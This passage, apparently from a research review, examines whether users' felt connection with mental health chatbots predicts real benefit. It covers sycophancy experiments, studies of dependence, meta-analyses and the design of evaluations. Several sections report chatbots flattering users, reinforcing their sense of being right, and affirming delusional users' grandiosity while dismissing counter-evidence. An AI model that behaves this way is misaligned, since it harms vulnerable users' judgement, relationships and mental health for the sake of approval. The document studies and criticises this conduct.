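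Participants preferred the chatbot that left them less willing to make amends. In an exploratory analysis of letters they wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply from the chatbot, compared with 50% after an affirming one.

One of the imagined-dispute experiments also varied whether the reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends. This suggests that the harm came from agreement rather than warmth, though reading one warm reply is very different from weeks of warm conversation.

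These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so we can't tell how much the affirming replies discouraged apologies and how much the critical ones encouraged them. They measured participants' intentions after a single exchange, not their mental health.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, dealt with several of these problems. It compared an affirming chatbot with an impartial one. After one conversation about a personal problem, 391 people rated the support they had received. The affirming chatbot scored 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for recognising the person's strengths, but only 0.07 higher for practical advice and new perspectives, which could easily be chance. Affirmation therefore strengthened something like the bond, but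 did not clearly improve the support closest to tasks.

Ibrahim and colleagues then randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations about situations such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose these situations because uncritical support could be harmful in them.

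People felt more understood by the affirming chatbot from the start, and this feeling grew over the three weeks even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. They also felt better after each conversation and rated it more helpful. But their emotional well-being was no better than that of people who used the other chatbots, and they felt no more understood by other people than the neutral group did. The higher helpfulness ratings suggest that agreement can also make people overestimate how much a chatbot helps them.

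People in the affirming group were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social contact than people in the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). A randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the affirming group about 56% of the time. The researchers planned this comparison only as exploratory, and the two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people. The difference is a sign of possible social harm, but it is not evidence that the chatbot made anyone depressed.

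In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the affirming one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose the other chatbots to say it had given the most useful advice.

In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied diaries, interviews and chat transcripts from 24 people who often used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. The chatbots' personalised and positive language seemed to encourage trust, but also to discourage people from remembering that they were talking to a machine.

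More flattery does not always lead to higher ratings, though. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be accurate, mildly flattering or strongly flattering, and compared these versions with the unmodified model. About 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 used one to improve their emails. People found the accurate version less respectful and satisfying than the others, but they rated the flattering versions no higher than the unmodified one.

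The unmodified model was already fairly agreeable. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, its accuracy was 60%, compared with 82% for the accurate version and 9% for the strongly flattering one. People may have become used to a certain amount of agreement and dislike getting less. Which version people used had no detectable effect on how often they changed their opinions or on the quality of their emails. But with only about 50 people per version, each study was probably too small to detect differences of less than about half a standard deviation.

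### Reliance and dependence

Relying on a chatbot is healthy when it helps and leaves room for other support. Dependence is a continued or growing desire for the chatbot that isn't matched by benefit, or that displaces other support. The amount of use can't distinguish the two. Two students might each spend an hour a night with the same chatbot and rate their bond with it 4.5 out of 5, even though one is sleeping better and sees friends as often as before, while the other is as depressed as two months ago and has stopped calling their sister.

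Some signs of dependence occur only with software that seems to have feelings. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius et al., 2022) analysed 582 posts about mental health from a Reddit community for Replika users. It found emotional dependence similar to that in human relationships, with users feeling that Replika had its own needs and emotions and that they had to look after them. On an alliance questionnaire, this sense of duty could easily be mistaken for a strong bond.

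Researchers have looked for dependence in several ways, and each sign can have a more innocent explanation.

| Possible sign | How researchers have looked for it | More innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Distress at losing access | Kirk and colleagues asked whether people were sad that the week's conversations were over | a pleasant routine is ending |
| Wanting it more but enjoying it less | Kirk and colleagues tracked both for a month | both changes may be tiny |
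| Preferring it to people for advice | Ibrahim and colleagues asked about this every week | the person has nobody suitable to ask |
| Spending less time with people | Fang and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues asked about social contact | the person has exams or has just moved house |
| Feeling responsible for its needs | Laestadius and colleagues analysed posts | the person is knowingly playing a role |

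Wanting to use a chatbot again does not by itself show dependence, since patients who are recovering also keep their next appointment. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless use the word "dependence" in their title, based largely on people's trust in the chatbot and their stated wish to use it again. Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to measuring whether chatbots displace other people. On a seven-point scale, the gap between people's inclination to seek advice from friends and family and their inclination to seek it from the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller with the affirming chatbot than with the neutral one. Their preferences had shifted, but they had not begun to see less of other people.

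Displacement is also possible only if the person has access to other support. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 people in the United States who used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health. The researchers attribute such use partly to a shortage of clinicians, inadequate insurance and isolation. For someone facing a long wait for therapy, nightly use may be the best option available. It may still become dependence if the person feels no better and stops looking for other help.

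Shame about using a chatbot for support is a poor sign of dependence on it, because people can feel ashamed of a habit that is doing them good. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, some ChatGPT users described comfort and closeness, while others felt embarrassed about being comforted by an algorithm. One 23-year-old woman said she "felt like a loser" and rather empty. *Like a Therapist, But Not* found similar guilt even among people who said that AI had helped them.

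### Company in place of treatment

*Like a Therapist, But Not* provides much of the evidence that people can bond with a chatbot for company and regret it. The researchers started with 4.7 million posts from 47 Reddit communities about mental health and narrowed them to 5,126 about using AI for therapy or emotional support. Language models then labelled each post for its sentiment towards AI and the three parts of the alliance.

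The paper reports the links as Cramér's V, which measures how closely two sets of categories are related, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The analysis leaves out posts with neutral sentiment and posts that don't mention the part of the alliance being analyzed.

| Part of the alliance | Posts | Association with sentiment (V) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2,414 | 0.93 |
| Goals | 1,954 | 0.79 |
| Bond | 855 | 0.12 |

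If both labels split the posts evenly, a V of 0.93 would mean that they matched in 96 or 97 of every 100 posts. A V of 0.12 would mean that they matched in 56, compared with 50 by chance.

The figure for tasks is weaker evidence than it looks because the task label, like some items in alliance questionnaires, already covered benefit. It recorded whether the AI was helping with things such as coping or journaling. The weak result for the bond is more informative. People who felt understood by the AI were only slightly more likely to be positive about it than people who didn't. Labelling errors don't explain the gap between the two results, since the model's labels agreed with the researchers' labels slightly better for the bond than for tasks.

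Posts about companionship were more often negative than posts about emotional support or organising daily life. They were also more likely to describe a weak bond with the AI and a poor fit between the AI and the person's aims. When posts combined a strong bond with negative sentiment, they often described overattachment, including addiction and emotional dependence. Anyone who feels close to a chatbot and is unhappy about it is likely to complain of being too close, so this pattern doesn't tell us how often strong bonds cause problems.

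Sentiment also doesn't measure symptoms. A person can write fondly about a chatbot while their PHQ-9 score stays at 16, or resent one that helped them through a bad winter. The researchers say they did not evaluate mental health outcomes. People who tried a chatbot and had no strong feelings about it probably didn't post.

Some people in the posts, often with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, used AI to seek reassurance. Someone might ask whether a headache could be a tumour, feel calmer, and ask again an hour later. Each reply may feel kind, but according to clinical models of anxiety, repeated reassurance keeps the fear going. The same replies could therefore make someone feel closer to the chatbot and prolong their anxiety.

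### Evidence that closeness helps

The most direct claim that feeling close does help comes from a University of Sussex press release about research by Runyu Shi, Dimitra Petrakaki and others. *AI therapy works best when you feel emotionally close to your chatbot* (Welstead, 2025), published on 10 December 2025, said that therapy was more successful when users developed emotional intimacy with the AI. Eight days later, a revised version, *Mental health apps work best when you feel emotionally close* (Welstead, 2025), made the weaker claim that people experience positive changes in their well-being when they develop this intimacy.

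The study analysed feedback from 4,000 users of Wysa, who often called it a friend, companion or therapist. The study describes a loop in which people disclose something personal, feel safe and grateful, notice changes such as more confidence or energy, and gradually become closer to the app. A bond could plausibly help in this way, because someone who feels safe may admit to problems they would otherwise hide.

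But feedback can't establish that Wysa works best for those who feel closest to it. Neither press release mentions a symptom questionnaire or a comparison between users who felt close to the app and those who didn't. Some people may have described the app more warmly because they had already improved. Shi, too, warns that people can get stuck in a loop in which dangerous perceptions go unchallenged.

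Other studies of Wysa add little evidence on this question. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, 30 people used Wysa while in the referral process for mental health care and 16 did not. Quality of life barely changed in either group over 12 weeks. Some users found the app non-judgemental, but another said its tone could seem sarcastic or critical to someone in a vulnerable state. *Mapping the Process of Engagement With Digital Health Interventions* describes a randomised trial of Wysa that was too small for a reliable analysis of symptoms. People who felt positive about the app used it more at first, but there was little evidence that using it led them to practise its techniques elsewhere.

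A trial with Replika provides better evidence that a companion chatbot can help. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness* (Hedrih, 2025) describes how Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo randomly assigned 120 severely lonely college students in China to Replika or to the usual psychological support, which included counselling and educational events. Students assigned to Replika were less lonely and less socially anxious after one, three and five months, and had become more resilient and more confident in social situations.

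Lu and Guo's result differs from that of Guingrich and Graziano's trial, in which Replika had no significant effect on loneliness. Several differences between the trials may explain this. Lu and Guo chose students who were already very lonely and so had more room to improve, and their trial lasted months instead of three weeks. Besides having the chatbot's company, their students followed a detailed plan of what Bordin would call tasks, which included sharing their feelings, having deep conversations and completing psychological assessments.

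The students probably knew which group the researchers expected to do better, and they rated their own loneliness, so some of the difference may reflect their expectations. The trial is still good evidence that a chatbot's company can help lonely people. But Hedrih's account includes no measure of closeness to Replika, so we can't tell whether the students who felt closest to it improved most.

*Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) did relate closeness to loneliness. Sahandi and Banks analysed a survey of 467 adults in the United States and UK who used AI socially, three-quarters of them mainly through general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. They used a statistical method to sort people into five profiles by how they related to the AI. The averages below are on scales from 1 to 7.

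| Profile | Share of users | Closeness to the AI | Relatedness | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 1.00 | 2.67 | 4.05 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 2.28 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 3.38 | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 4.58 | 5.10 | 3.39 |
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 5.69 | 6.00 | 2.63 |

Relatedness is the sense of closeness and care that people get from using the AI. The profiles explained 34% of the differences in relatedness but only 4% in loneliness. Of the two largest groups, intimate-casual users felt about twice as close to their AI as disengaged users did, but both groups were equally lonely.

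The closest group was the least lonely, however, which counts against the idea that only desperately isolated people bond with AI. The 4% figure isn't negligible either, since alliance explains about the same share of the variation in outcomes in internet-based programmes. But the closest group contained only about 30 people, and everyone answered the survey only once, so the direction of the effect is unclear. Their AI may have made them less lonely, or people with plenty of friends may find it easier to enjoy an AI companion.

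### Who is more likely to feel close without benefiting

The experiments don't support the idea that agreeable chatbots mislead mainly people who are isolated or especially trusting. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the main effects did not differ reliably with people's social ties, agreeableness or earlier trust in AI advice. Cheng and colleagues found their effects across a wide range of people, although seeing the source of the advice as objective strengthened the effects on judgement.

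These results don't rule out differences between groups, because detecting them takes far more people than detecting an average effect. If Ibrahim and colleagues' four groups were equal, each had about 341 people. Suppose we divide them into those with many friends and those with few, and ask whether the effect of the affirming chatbot differs between the halves. The smallest difference that the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

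2 × 2.8 × √(2 ÷ 341) ≈ 0.43 standard deviations

which is more than twice the effect on social satisfaction itself.

What people want from the chatbot seems a better guide than their personality to who will feel close without getting better, but the evidence for this is weaker. The Reddit posts suggest it happens to people who seek reassurance or company without a goal they want the AI's help with. Lu and Guo's lonely students are a partial exception, though they had a plan to follow. No trial has compared people who want company with people who want treatment and measured both closeness and symptoms.

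The same agreeable reply may also help one person and harm another. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some ChatGPT users feared that constant validation would make people feel justified in cutting off friends and family, while others linked such validation to established principles of psychotherapy. Being told they did nothing wrong may help people who blame themselves for everything, but it probably won't help people who blame everyone else.

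The risk is clearest for people who are losing touch with reality. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots described the user as having grand significance in 37.5% of their messages, and sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's beliefs. A person in that state may feel better understood than ever while becoming more unwell. But these logs come from conversations that had already gone badly wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how many users are at risk.

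## Deciding whether alliance can stand in for health outcomes

A developer with two versions of a chatbot might want to release the one that users rate higher on alliance after two weeks, without waiting to see which version improves symptoms more. This would make alliance a surrogate endpoint, a measure used in place of the outcome that matters because effects on the measure are expected to predict effects on that outcome.

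Relying on surrogate outcomes has harmed patients before. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but a large trial found that more patients died on two of these drugs than on a placebo.

Alliance can stand in for health outcomes only if chatbots that raise alliance more also reduce symptoms more. Ash's users with a stronger alliance improved more, but that finding alone isn't enough.

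### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions under which a trial could safely use a surrogate. For a trial that compares a new chatbot with an older one, they amount to the following:

1. The new chatbot changes alliance.
2. The new chatbot changes symptoms.
3. People with a stronger alliance have fewer symptoms.
4. Among people with equally strong alliances, symptoms no longer depend on which chatbot they used.

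The condition about equally strong alliances is the hardest to meet. Suppose average PHQ-9 scores are 2 points lower with the new chatbot. If the whole benefit comes through alliance, people who rate the alliance 3.5 should have the same average score whichever chatbot they used. If they average 9.0 with the new chatbot and 10.5 with the old one, most of the benefit came from something else, and a developer who looked only at alliance would miss that part. The Kai trial suggests that this can happen, since students found Kai about as warm as the group therapists but ended up less anxious with Kai.

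This condition is difficult to check properly. Someone who gives a cold chatbot an alliance rating of 3.5 is probably a more generous rater than someone who gives a warm one the same rating, so people with equal ratings may not be comparable, even in a randomised trial. Both groups also need something to rate. The Therabot trial can't contribute, however large its benefit, because its control group was on a waiting list and had no alliance to rate.

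A single trial also can't show whether the same pattern will hold for another chatbot. Around 2000, Marc Buyse and other statisticians developed a method that compares results across trials. For each trial, researchers calculate how much the treatment changed the surrogate and how much it changed the outcome, relative to the control group. If trials with larger effects on the surrogate consistently have larger effects on the outcome, the surrogate can help predict the result of a new trial.

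### Five invented trials

The table shows five invented trials, each comparing a new chatbot with an older one. "Extra alliance" is how much higher the new chatbot's average rating was on the 1-to-5 scale. "Extra improvement" is how many more points PHQ-9 scores fell with the new chatbot. The last column shows what the extra improvement might be if alliance were a good surrogate.

| Trial | Correlation between users' alliance and improvement | Extra alliance | Extra improvement | Extra improvement if alliance were a good surrogate |
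|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| **Correlation with extra alliance across trials** | | | **0.00** | **0.90** |

Within every trial, users with a stronger alliance improve more, and the correlation is about as strong as in face-to-face therapy. Across trials, however, extra alliance doesn't predict extra improvement.

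This could easily happen if differences in hopefulness between users produced the correlation of about 0.3 within each trial, while the chatbots differed for other reasons. Perhaps the developers in trial 5 only made their chatbot friendlier, while those in trial 1 only improved the exercises. A health service that chose a chatbot by its alliance score would pick the one from trial 5, which had half the benefit of the one from trial 1.

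Alliance could also be a good surrogate even if it barely correlates with outcomes among individual users. That correlation may be weak because ratings differ mainly in how generously people give high marks, a habit that averages out between randomly assigned groups. We therefore can't tell whether alliance is a good surrogate from the weak correlations for Clare or the stronger ones for Ash.

Five trials would be too few for a convincing test, because the correlation across them would have to exceed 0.88 to be reliably different from zero. With twenty trials, it would have to exceed 0.44.

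### Pooled effects on depression and anxiety

Researchers have plenty of data for the improvement column of such a table. *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026) combines trials of all kinds of mental health chatbots. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (2026) covers only CBT chatbots for adults with at least mild symptoms. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is limited to depression.

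*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a fourth review, which covers only generative AI and was published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. The effects below are in standard deviations, and positive numbers favour the chatbot.

| Review | Trials | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sohn and colleagues | 39 | 0.31 (0.17 to 0.46) | 0.28 (0.05 to 0.51) |
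| CBT chatbots | 29 | 0.55 (0.40 to 0.70) | 0.26 (0.14 to 0.37) |
| Huang and colleagues | 11 | 0.46 (−0.10 to 1.02) | – |
| Generative AI, from Yesil | 20 | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.31) |

If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the effects on depression range from about 1 point to nearly 3. The four reviews share many trials, so their agreement that chatbots help somewhat with depression is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be.

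Differences in participants' symptoms explain some of the differences in results. Sohn and colleagues found an effect on depression of 0.64 in clinical samples, 0.34 in people with milder symptoms and 0.07 in people recruited without regard to symptoms. The CBT review excluded the last group, which probably helps explain its larger average.

The headline about generative AI is fair only if it means that the benefit is unproven, not that there is none. A more cautious calculation in that review gives an interval for depression from −0.04 to 0.46, which includes both no effect and a useful one. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (2025), a review of 17 comparisons in adolescents and young adults, reports an overall effect on depression of 0.43. The effect of generative chatbots alone was not statistically significant there either, although the estimate was potentially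 large. Sohn and colleagues found no reliable difference between generative chatbots and those that select prepared replies.

Trial quality is a bigger worry. Sohn and colleagues judged 35 of their 39 trials to be at high risk of bias, and the generative AI review rated 14 of its 20 at high risk and only two at low risk. One common reason is that participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. Such ratings could also mislead anyone testing alliance as a surrogate. If people who like a chatbot describe their mood more favourably out of goodwill, chatbots that raise alliance more will also seem to reduce symptoms more, even if nobody's health has improved.

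The trials' results vary widely. The CBT review estimates that a chatbot's true effect on depression in a new setting could lie anywhere from 1.23 standard deviations better than the control to 0.13 worse. Alliance might explain some of that variation, but neither this review nor Sohn and colleagues tested whether it does. They compared trials by factors such as participants' symptoms, length of treatment and type of chatbot.

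### Trials with a stronger comparison

A trial can show what a better alliance adds only if the comparison group also has something to form an alliance with. The evidence is mixed on whether chatbots look less effective in such trials. In the CBT review, the effect on anxiety was smaller against active controls (0.18) than against passive ones such as waiting lists (0.28), while the effect on depression was slightly larger against active controls (0.60) than against passive ones (0.49). Neither difference was reliable, and Sohn and colleagues also found no reliable difference by type of control.

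The CBT review's "active" category is broad, though. It covers usual treatment and anything that gives people similar attention. It includes the e-book that XiaoE's comparison group received, although few people form much of an alliance with an e-book.

Comparing a chatbot with another chatbot is a harder test than comparing it with an inactive control. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (2026), a review of trials with university students, found an effect on depression of 0.41 in three comparisons with inactive or minimal controls. In two comparisons between a problem-solving chatbot called MYLO and another conversational program, the effect was −0.17, slightly in favour of the other program. The interval runs from −0.91 to 0.58, so these two comparisons don't establish which program works better.

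Kuta and colleagues found that both their therapy chatbot and ordinary ChatGPT reduced depressive symptoms over three weeks compared with no intervention. Better results than no intervention are therefore poor evidence for any particular chatbot design.

In the generative AI review, Yesil reports that generative tools showed more empathy than rule-based systems and kept users more engaged, but did not build a stronger alliance than other active conversational programs. Improving a chatbot's empathy may therefore be a less reliable way to strengthen alliance than it seems.

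Only a few trials have measured both connection and health in both groups, and their results are mixed. XiaoE raised alliance compared with the e-book, and the CBT review lists it among the trials that significantly reduced symptoms. In the Oxford experiment, warmer models increased connection without any measurable benefit to health, which directly challenges using felt connection as a surrogate. The trials also used different questionnaires, so their results can't simply be plotted together.

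### Rating empathy from published descriptions

Huang and colleagues came closest to a trial-level test. Two of them read the published description of each chatbot and rated six features from 1 to 5, and a third reviewer settled disagreements. One feature, emotional responsiveness, was how well the chatbot adapted its replies to offer empathy. The researchers then pooled the trials with high ratings separately from those with low ratings.

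| Emotional responsiveness | Effect on depression | Odds of completing the programme, relative to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.63 (0.19 to 1.07) | 3.03 (1.45 to 6.36) |
| Low | 0.42 (0.09 to 0.76) | 0.87 (0.53 to 1.44) |

The more responsive chatbots did better on both measures, but the difference in depression was only 0.21, with an interval from about −0.34 to 0.76. The difference in completion was clearer, with an odds ratio about 3.5 times as high for the more responsive chatbots and an interval from about 1.4 to 8.5. This suggests that empathy may help keep people in a programme, which is useful only if the programme works.

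Other features that might bring people closer to a chatbot were associated with smaller effects. Chatbots that strongly encouraged users to disclose personal matters had an effect of 0.28 on depression, compared with 0.52 for the rest. Chatbots with deeper conversations had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.49 for the rest. None of these differences is reliable, and Huang and colleagues describe the whole analysis as exploratory.

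The effect listed for one of the 11 trials also looks wrong. Huang and colleagues list the effect in Woebot's first trial (2017) as 3.30 standard deviations, while Im and Woo give it as about 0.44. An effect of 3.30 would be roughly 16 points on the PHQ-9, more than half the scale. This is a guess, but someone may have entered a standard error instead of a standard deviation, which can inflate an effect several times over.

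The mistake, if it is one, probably makes empathy look less useful than it was. The Woebot trial almost certainly belongs to the group with low emotional responsiveness, because the results in the high group are too similar to include one so extreme. Correcting the mistake would lower the low group's effect of 0.42 and widen the gap between the groups. It would also undermine the review's most dramatic result, an effect of 1.90 for chatbots with timely, personalised feedback, which seems to depend on the same trial.

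Even without that problem, these ratings are based on researchers' descriptions of their chatbots. A team that is proud of its chatbot's empathy will probably write more about it, whether or not users noticed any.

### The Rosie trial

A trial published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2026 found no mental health benefit from a chatbot that nearly everyone used. In *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*, Gallagher (2026) reports that Norell and colleagues recruited 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups across the United States who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. They randomly assigned half to Rosie, a generative chatbot that answers maternal health questions, and half to a book club that sent them children's books every month.

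After a year, PHQ-9 scores were 0.23 points lower in the Rosie group (interval from 1.05 lower to 0.59 higher) and GAD-7 scores were 0.10 points higher (0.77 lower to 0.96 higher). Emergency visits, postpartum check-ups, contraceptive use and sleep did not differ reliably either. *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers*, a three-month pilot with 28 mothers, found no difference in depression or anxiety between the groups.

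This is weak evidence against therapy chatbots. Rosie is meant for health education, and covers pregnancy, parenting and child development, according to *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers*, which describes an earlier pilot. Participants in the main trial started with median scores of only 3 on the PHQ-9 and 2 on the GAD-7, so most had almost no room to improve. Sohn and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.07 standard deviations for people recruited without regard to symptoms. If PHQ-9 scores in the Rosie trial had a standard deviation of 4, that would be about 0.3 points, close to the 0.23 that the researchers found.

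The book club may have helped too. Its members could contact the study's staff, which the researchers suspect reduced the difference between the groups.

The trial is better evidence that use can't stand in for health outcomes. In the Rosie group, 98.4% of participants asked at least one question, though the researchers paid them $0.50 per question, up to $45. Heavier users slept about half an hour longer but scored 1.63 points higher on the GAD-7, an anxiety scale, which may be because anxious parents had more questions to ask.

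The trial can't test alliance in the same way. Veeva's *Rosie the Chatbot*, a registration entry for the trial, states that users would rate each answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down. This rates the answers rather than a working relationship, and the book club's members had no answers to rate.

### Using alliance as a warning sign

Alliance scores can be useful even if they can't stand in for health outcomes. People can't benefit from a chatbot they have stopped using, and a poor alliance may be an early sign that they are about to stop. The CBT review reports that where dropout was exceptionally high, people left because the chatbot gave inaccurate or irrelevant replies, which prevented any rapport. A few alliance questions in the first week might have revealed the problem before most of them left. The separate scores could also suggest what to fix, since users who like the chatbot but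 see no point in its exercises need different exercises rather than a warmer chatbot.

A low alliance rating only weakly predicts that an individual user will improve less than average. With a correlation of 0.30, as for Ash, about 29 of every 100 users in the lowest tenth for alliance would still improve more than average. With a correlation of 0.18, as for CanRelax, about 37 would.

High ratings are as fallible as low ones, because the same correlation applies to both, but the mistakes have different consequences. A false alarm from a low rating wastes the few minutes someone spends asking what was wrong, whereas a developer who takes a high rating as proof of recovery and stops checking symptoms may miss a user who is getting worse.

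High ratings also do little to distinguish a good chatbot from a mediocre one, because most chatbots get them. In the two trials in the CBT review that reported user satisfaction, 83% and 86% of users were satisfied. In four trials, 71% to 88% of participants were likely to recommend the chatbot. Yet the review's average effect on anxiety was small, and it was no longer reliable at follow-up.

Ratings can differ between groups even when the software performs equally well for them. Gallagher describes a project at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital in which 290 patients received text messages from an automated assistant after giving birth. The accuracy of its answers did not differ by race, but its net promoter score, the percentage of patients keen to recommend it minus the percentage of critics, was 53 among Black patients and 18 among White patients. A developer comparing two chatbots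 tested on different populations could easily mistake such a difference for a difference in quality.

Making alliance a target is also risky, because developers could raise it by making the chatbot more agreeable without improving the treatment. Even if alliance and health outcomes were correlated across today's chatbots, the correlation might disappear once developers began competing on alliance scores.

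Perhaps the strongest argument against using alliance as a surrogate is that it saves little time or money. Surrogates are most valuable when the real outcome takes years to appear or is expensive to measure, as with deaths from heart disease. Depression symptoms often begin to change within weeks, and the PHQ-9 is shorter than the WAI-SR, so a developer who can ask users about their alliance with a chatbot can nearly always ask about their depression too.

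Measuring alliance is still useful when there hasn't been time for symptoms to change, for example when a developer is testing a chatbot's new introduction on 30 people over a weekend. It can help the developer judge whether the introduction puts people off, but not whether the chatbot treats depression. It also can't replace monitoring for harm. In Sohn and colleagues' review, 23 of the 39 trials did not report systematic monitoring.

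## Designing an evaluation of a supportive chatbot

A developer who already asks users about their depression can add a few questions about alliance and test whether the answers predict who gets better. A suitable study might enrol adults who score at least 10 on the PHQ-9 and give them the chatbot for eight weeks. The harder decisions are whom to compare them with, when to survey them and what to ask besides the PHQ-9.

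### Comparison groups

Researchers can test whether alliance predicts improvement by studying only chatbot users, but they need comparison groups to find out whether the chatbot helps and whether feeling connected to it is part of the reason.

Comparing the chatbot with a waiting list would add little, because pooled trials already suggest that chatbots are better than nothing for depression, and people on the list have no alliance to rate. A self-help text with the same exercises is a tougher comparison. If chatbot users improve more than readers of the text, the conversation must have added something, but that could as easily be the reminders or personal advice as the bond.

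Only a comparison with a less warm version of the same chatbot can isolate the effect of users' connection with it. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Executive Summary* (2025), the briefing paper for its November 2025 advisory meeting on generative AI devices for mental health, recommends similar matching. It explains that many people in mental health trials improve on a placebo, so the control should match the treatment in everything except its therapeutic element. For example, people should use both for the same length of time and find them equally easy to use.

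Versions of a generative chatbot are difficult to match closely. Elahimanesh and colleagues built their three versions on the same model, with the same interface, and did not tell participants which one they had. Even so, the staged version sent each person about 21 messages averaging 230 characters, while the plain version sent about 10 averaging 635. A developer should therefore try the warm and cooler versions on a few dozen people first, and compare how long the replies are, which exercises each version offers and how often it simply agrees.

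Participants will know whether they have a chatbot or a text, but they don't need to know which version of the chatbot they have. Law360 reports that the FDA typically relies on double-blind trials for digital mental health treatments without AI, and that FDA official Pamela Scott was open to advice on how to blind a chatbot study.

### What to measure and when

| Time | What to measure | Reason |
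|---|---|---|
| Before the start | symptoms, functioning, social contact, expectations | people start from different places |
| Weeks 1, 2 and 4 | alliance and symptoms | to see which changes first |
| Week 8, when access ends | all of these, signs of dependence, and a clinician's interview | to measure the main outcome |
| Week 20 | symptoms, functioning, social contact, dependence, and a second interview | to see what lasts without the chatbot |

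The main analysis would use the week-2 alliance rating to predict symptoms at week 8, after adjusting for improvement by week 2. The design includes week-1 measurements because Ash's users had already improved a lot when they first rated the alliance.

A clinician's interview makes the results depend less on how each person tends to answer questions, though the interviewer still relies on what the person says. The interviewer shouldn't know which group the person was in. Questions about days of work missed or evenings spent with friends are more concrete than questions about mood.

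Studies of digital treatments often don't measure functioning. *Strength of Evidence to Support Decision-Making* (Hopkin, Coole and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 studies behind decisions by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service on what to use. Only 43 of the studies measured quality of life, functioning or well-being, and between them they used 34 measures. An established questionnaire would make the results easier to compare.

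Following up after access ends can distinguish skills from comfort. A student who has learned to question harsh thoughts should be able to keep doing so, whereas relief from having a chatbot to talk to at midnight may fade. Researchers should also ask what people used instead. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, 2026) tested a prototype from the company Spring Health on 125 American adults for two weeks. About three-quarters had used an AI chatbot before, and a quarter had used one for their mental health, so many people in a trial like this would probably switch to ChatGPT.

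Average scores can hide people who get worse. If nine users in ten improve by 3 points on the PHQ-9 and the tenth gets 6 points worse, the average score still improves by 2.1 points. The report should therefore give the number of people in each group whose score worsened by at least 5 points, a change that clinicians commonly treat as meaningful.

An evaluation should also report how often the chatbot missed someone in danger. In the Spring Health pilot, software flagged 10 of the 125 participants for possible risk. Clinicians read the flagged conversations within two hours and decided that nobody needed a call. This shows that the software raised false alarms, but not how many crises it missed. To find out, clinicians would have to read a random sample of the conversations it had not flagged. If they read 300 and found no missed crisis, then probably fewer than 1% of all unflagged conversations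 would contain one.

### An analysis plan fixed in advance

Four alliance scores (tasks, goals, bond and total), three outcomes and three rating times make 36 possible correlations. Even if alliance were unrelated to recovery, about two would, on average, pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance.

Researchers can guard against selective reporting by registering one main test before anyone enrols. The plan would specify the alliance score, the outcome, the variables to adjust for and how to handle missing answers. Separate results for the task and bond parts of the alliance score would still be worth publishing as exploratory findings. Hopkin and colleagues examined 72 publicly available studies and found that 37 had a registration or a published protocol.

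Evaluators should also specify in the plan what result would count against the claim that alliance predicts outcomes. If 240 people give complete data and the correlation is zero, the 95% confidence interval will run from −0.13 to 0.13. That would rule out a correlation as strong as the one in face-to-face therapy, but not a weak one of 0.10.

### How many people to enrol

The number of people needed depends mainly on how strong the correlation is likely to be. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation *r*,

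n = (2.80 ÷ z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

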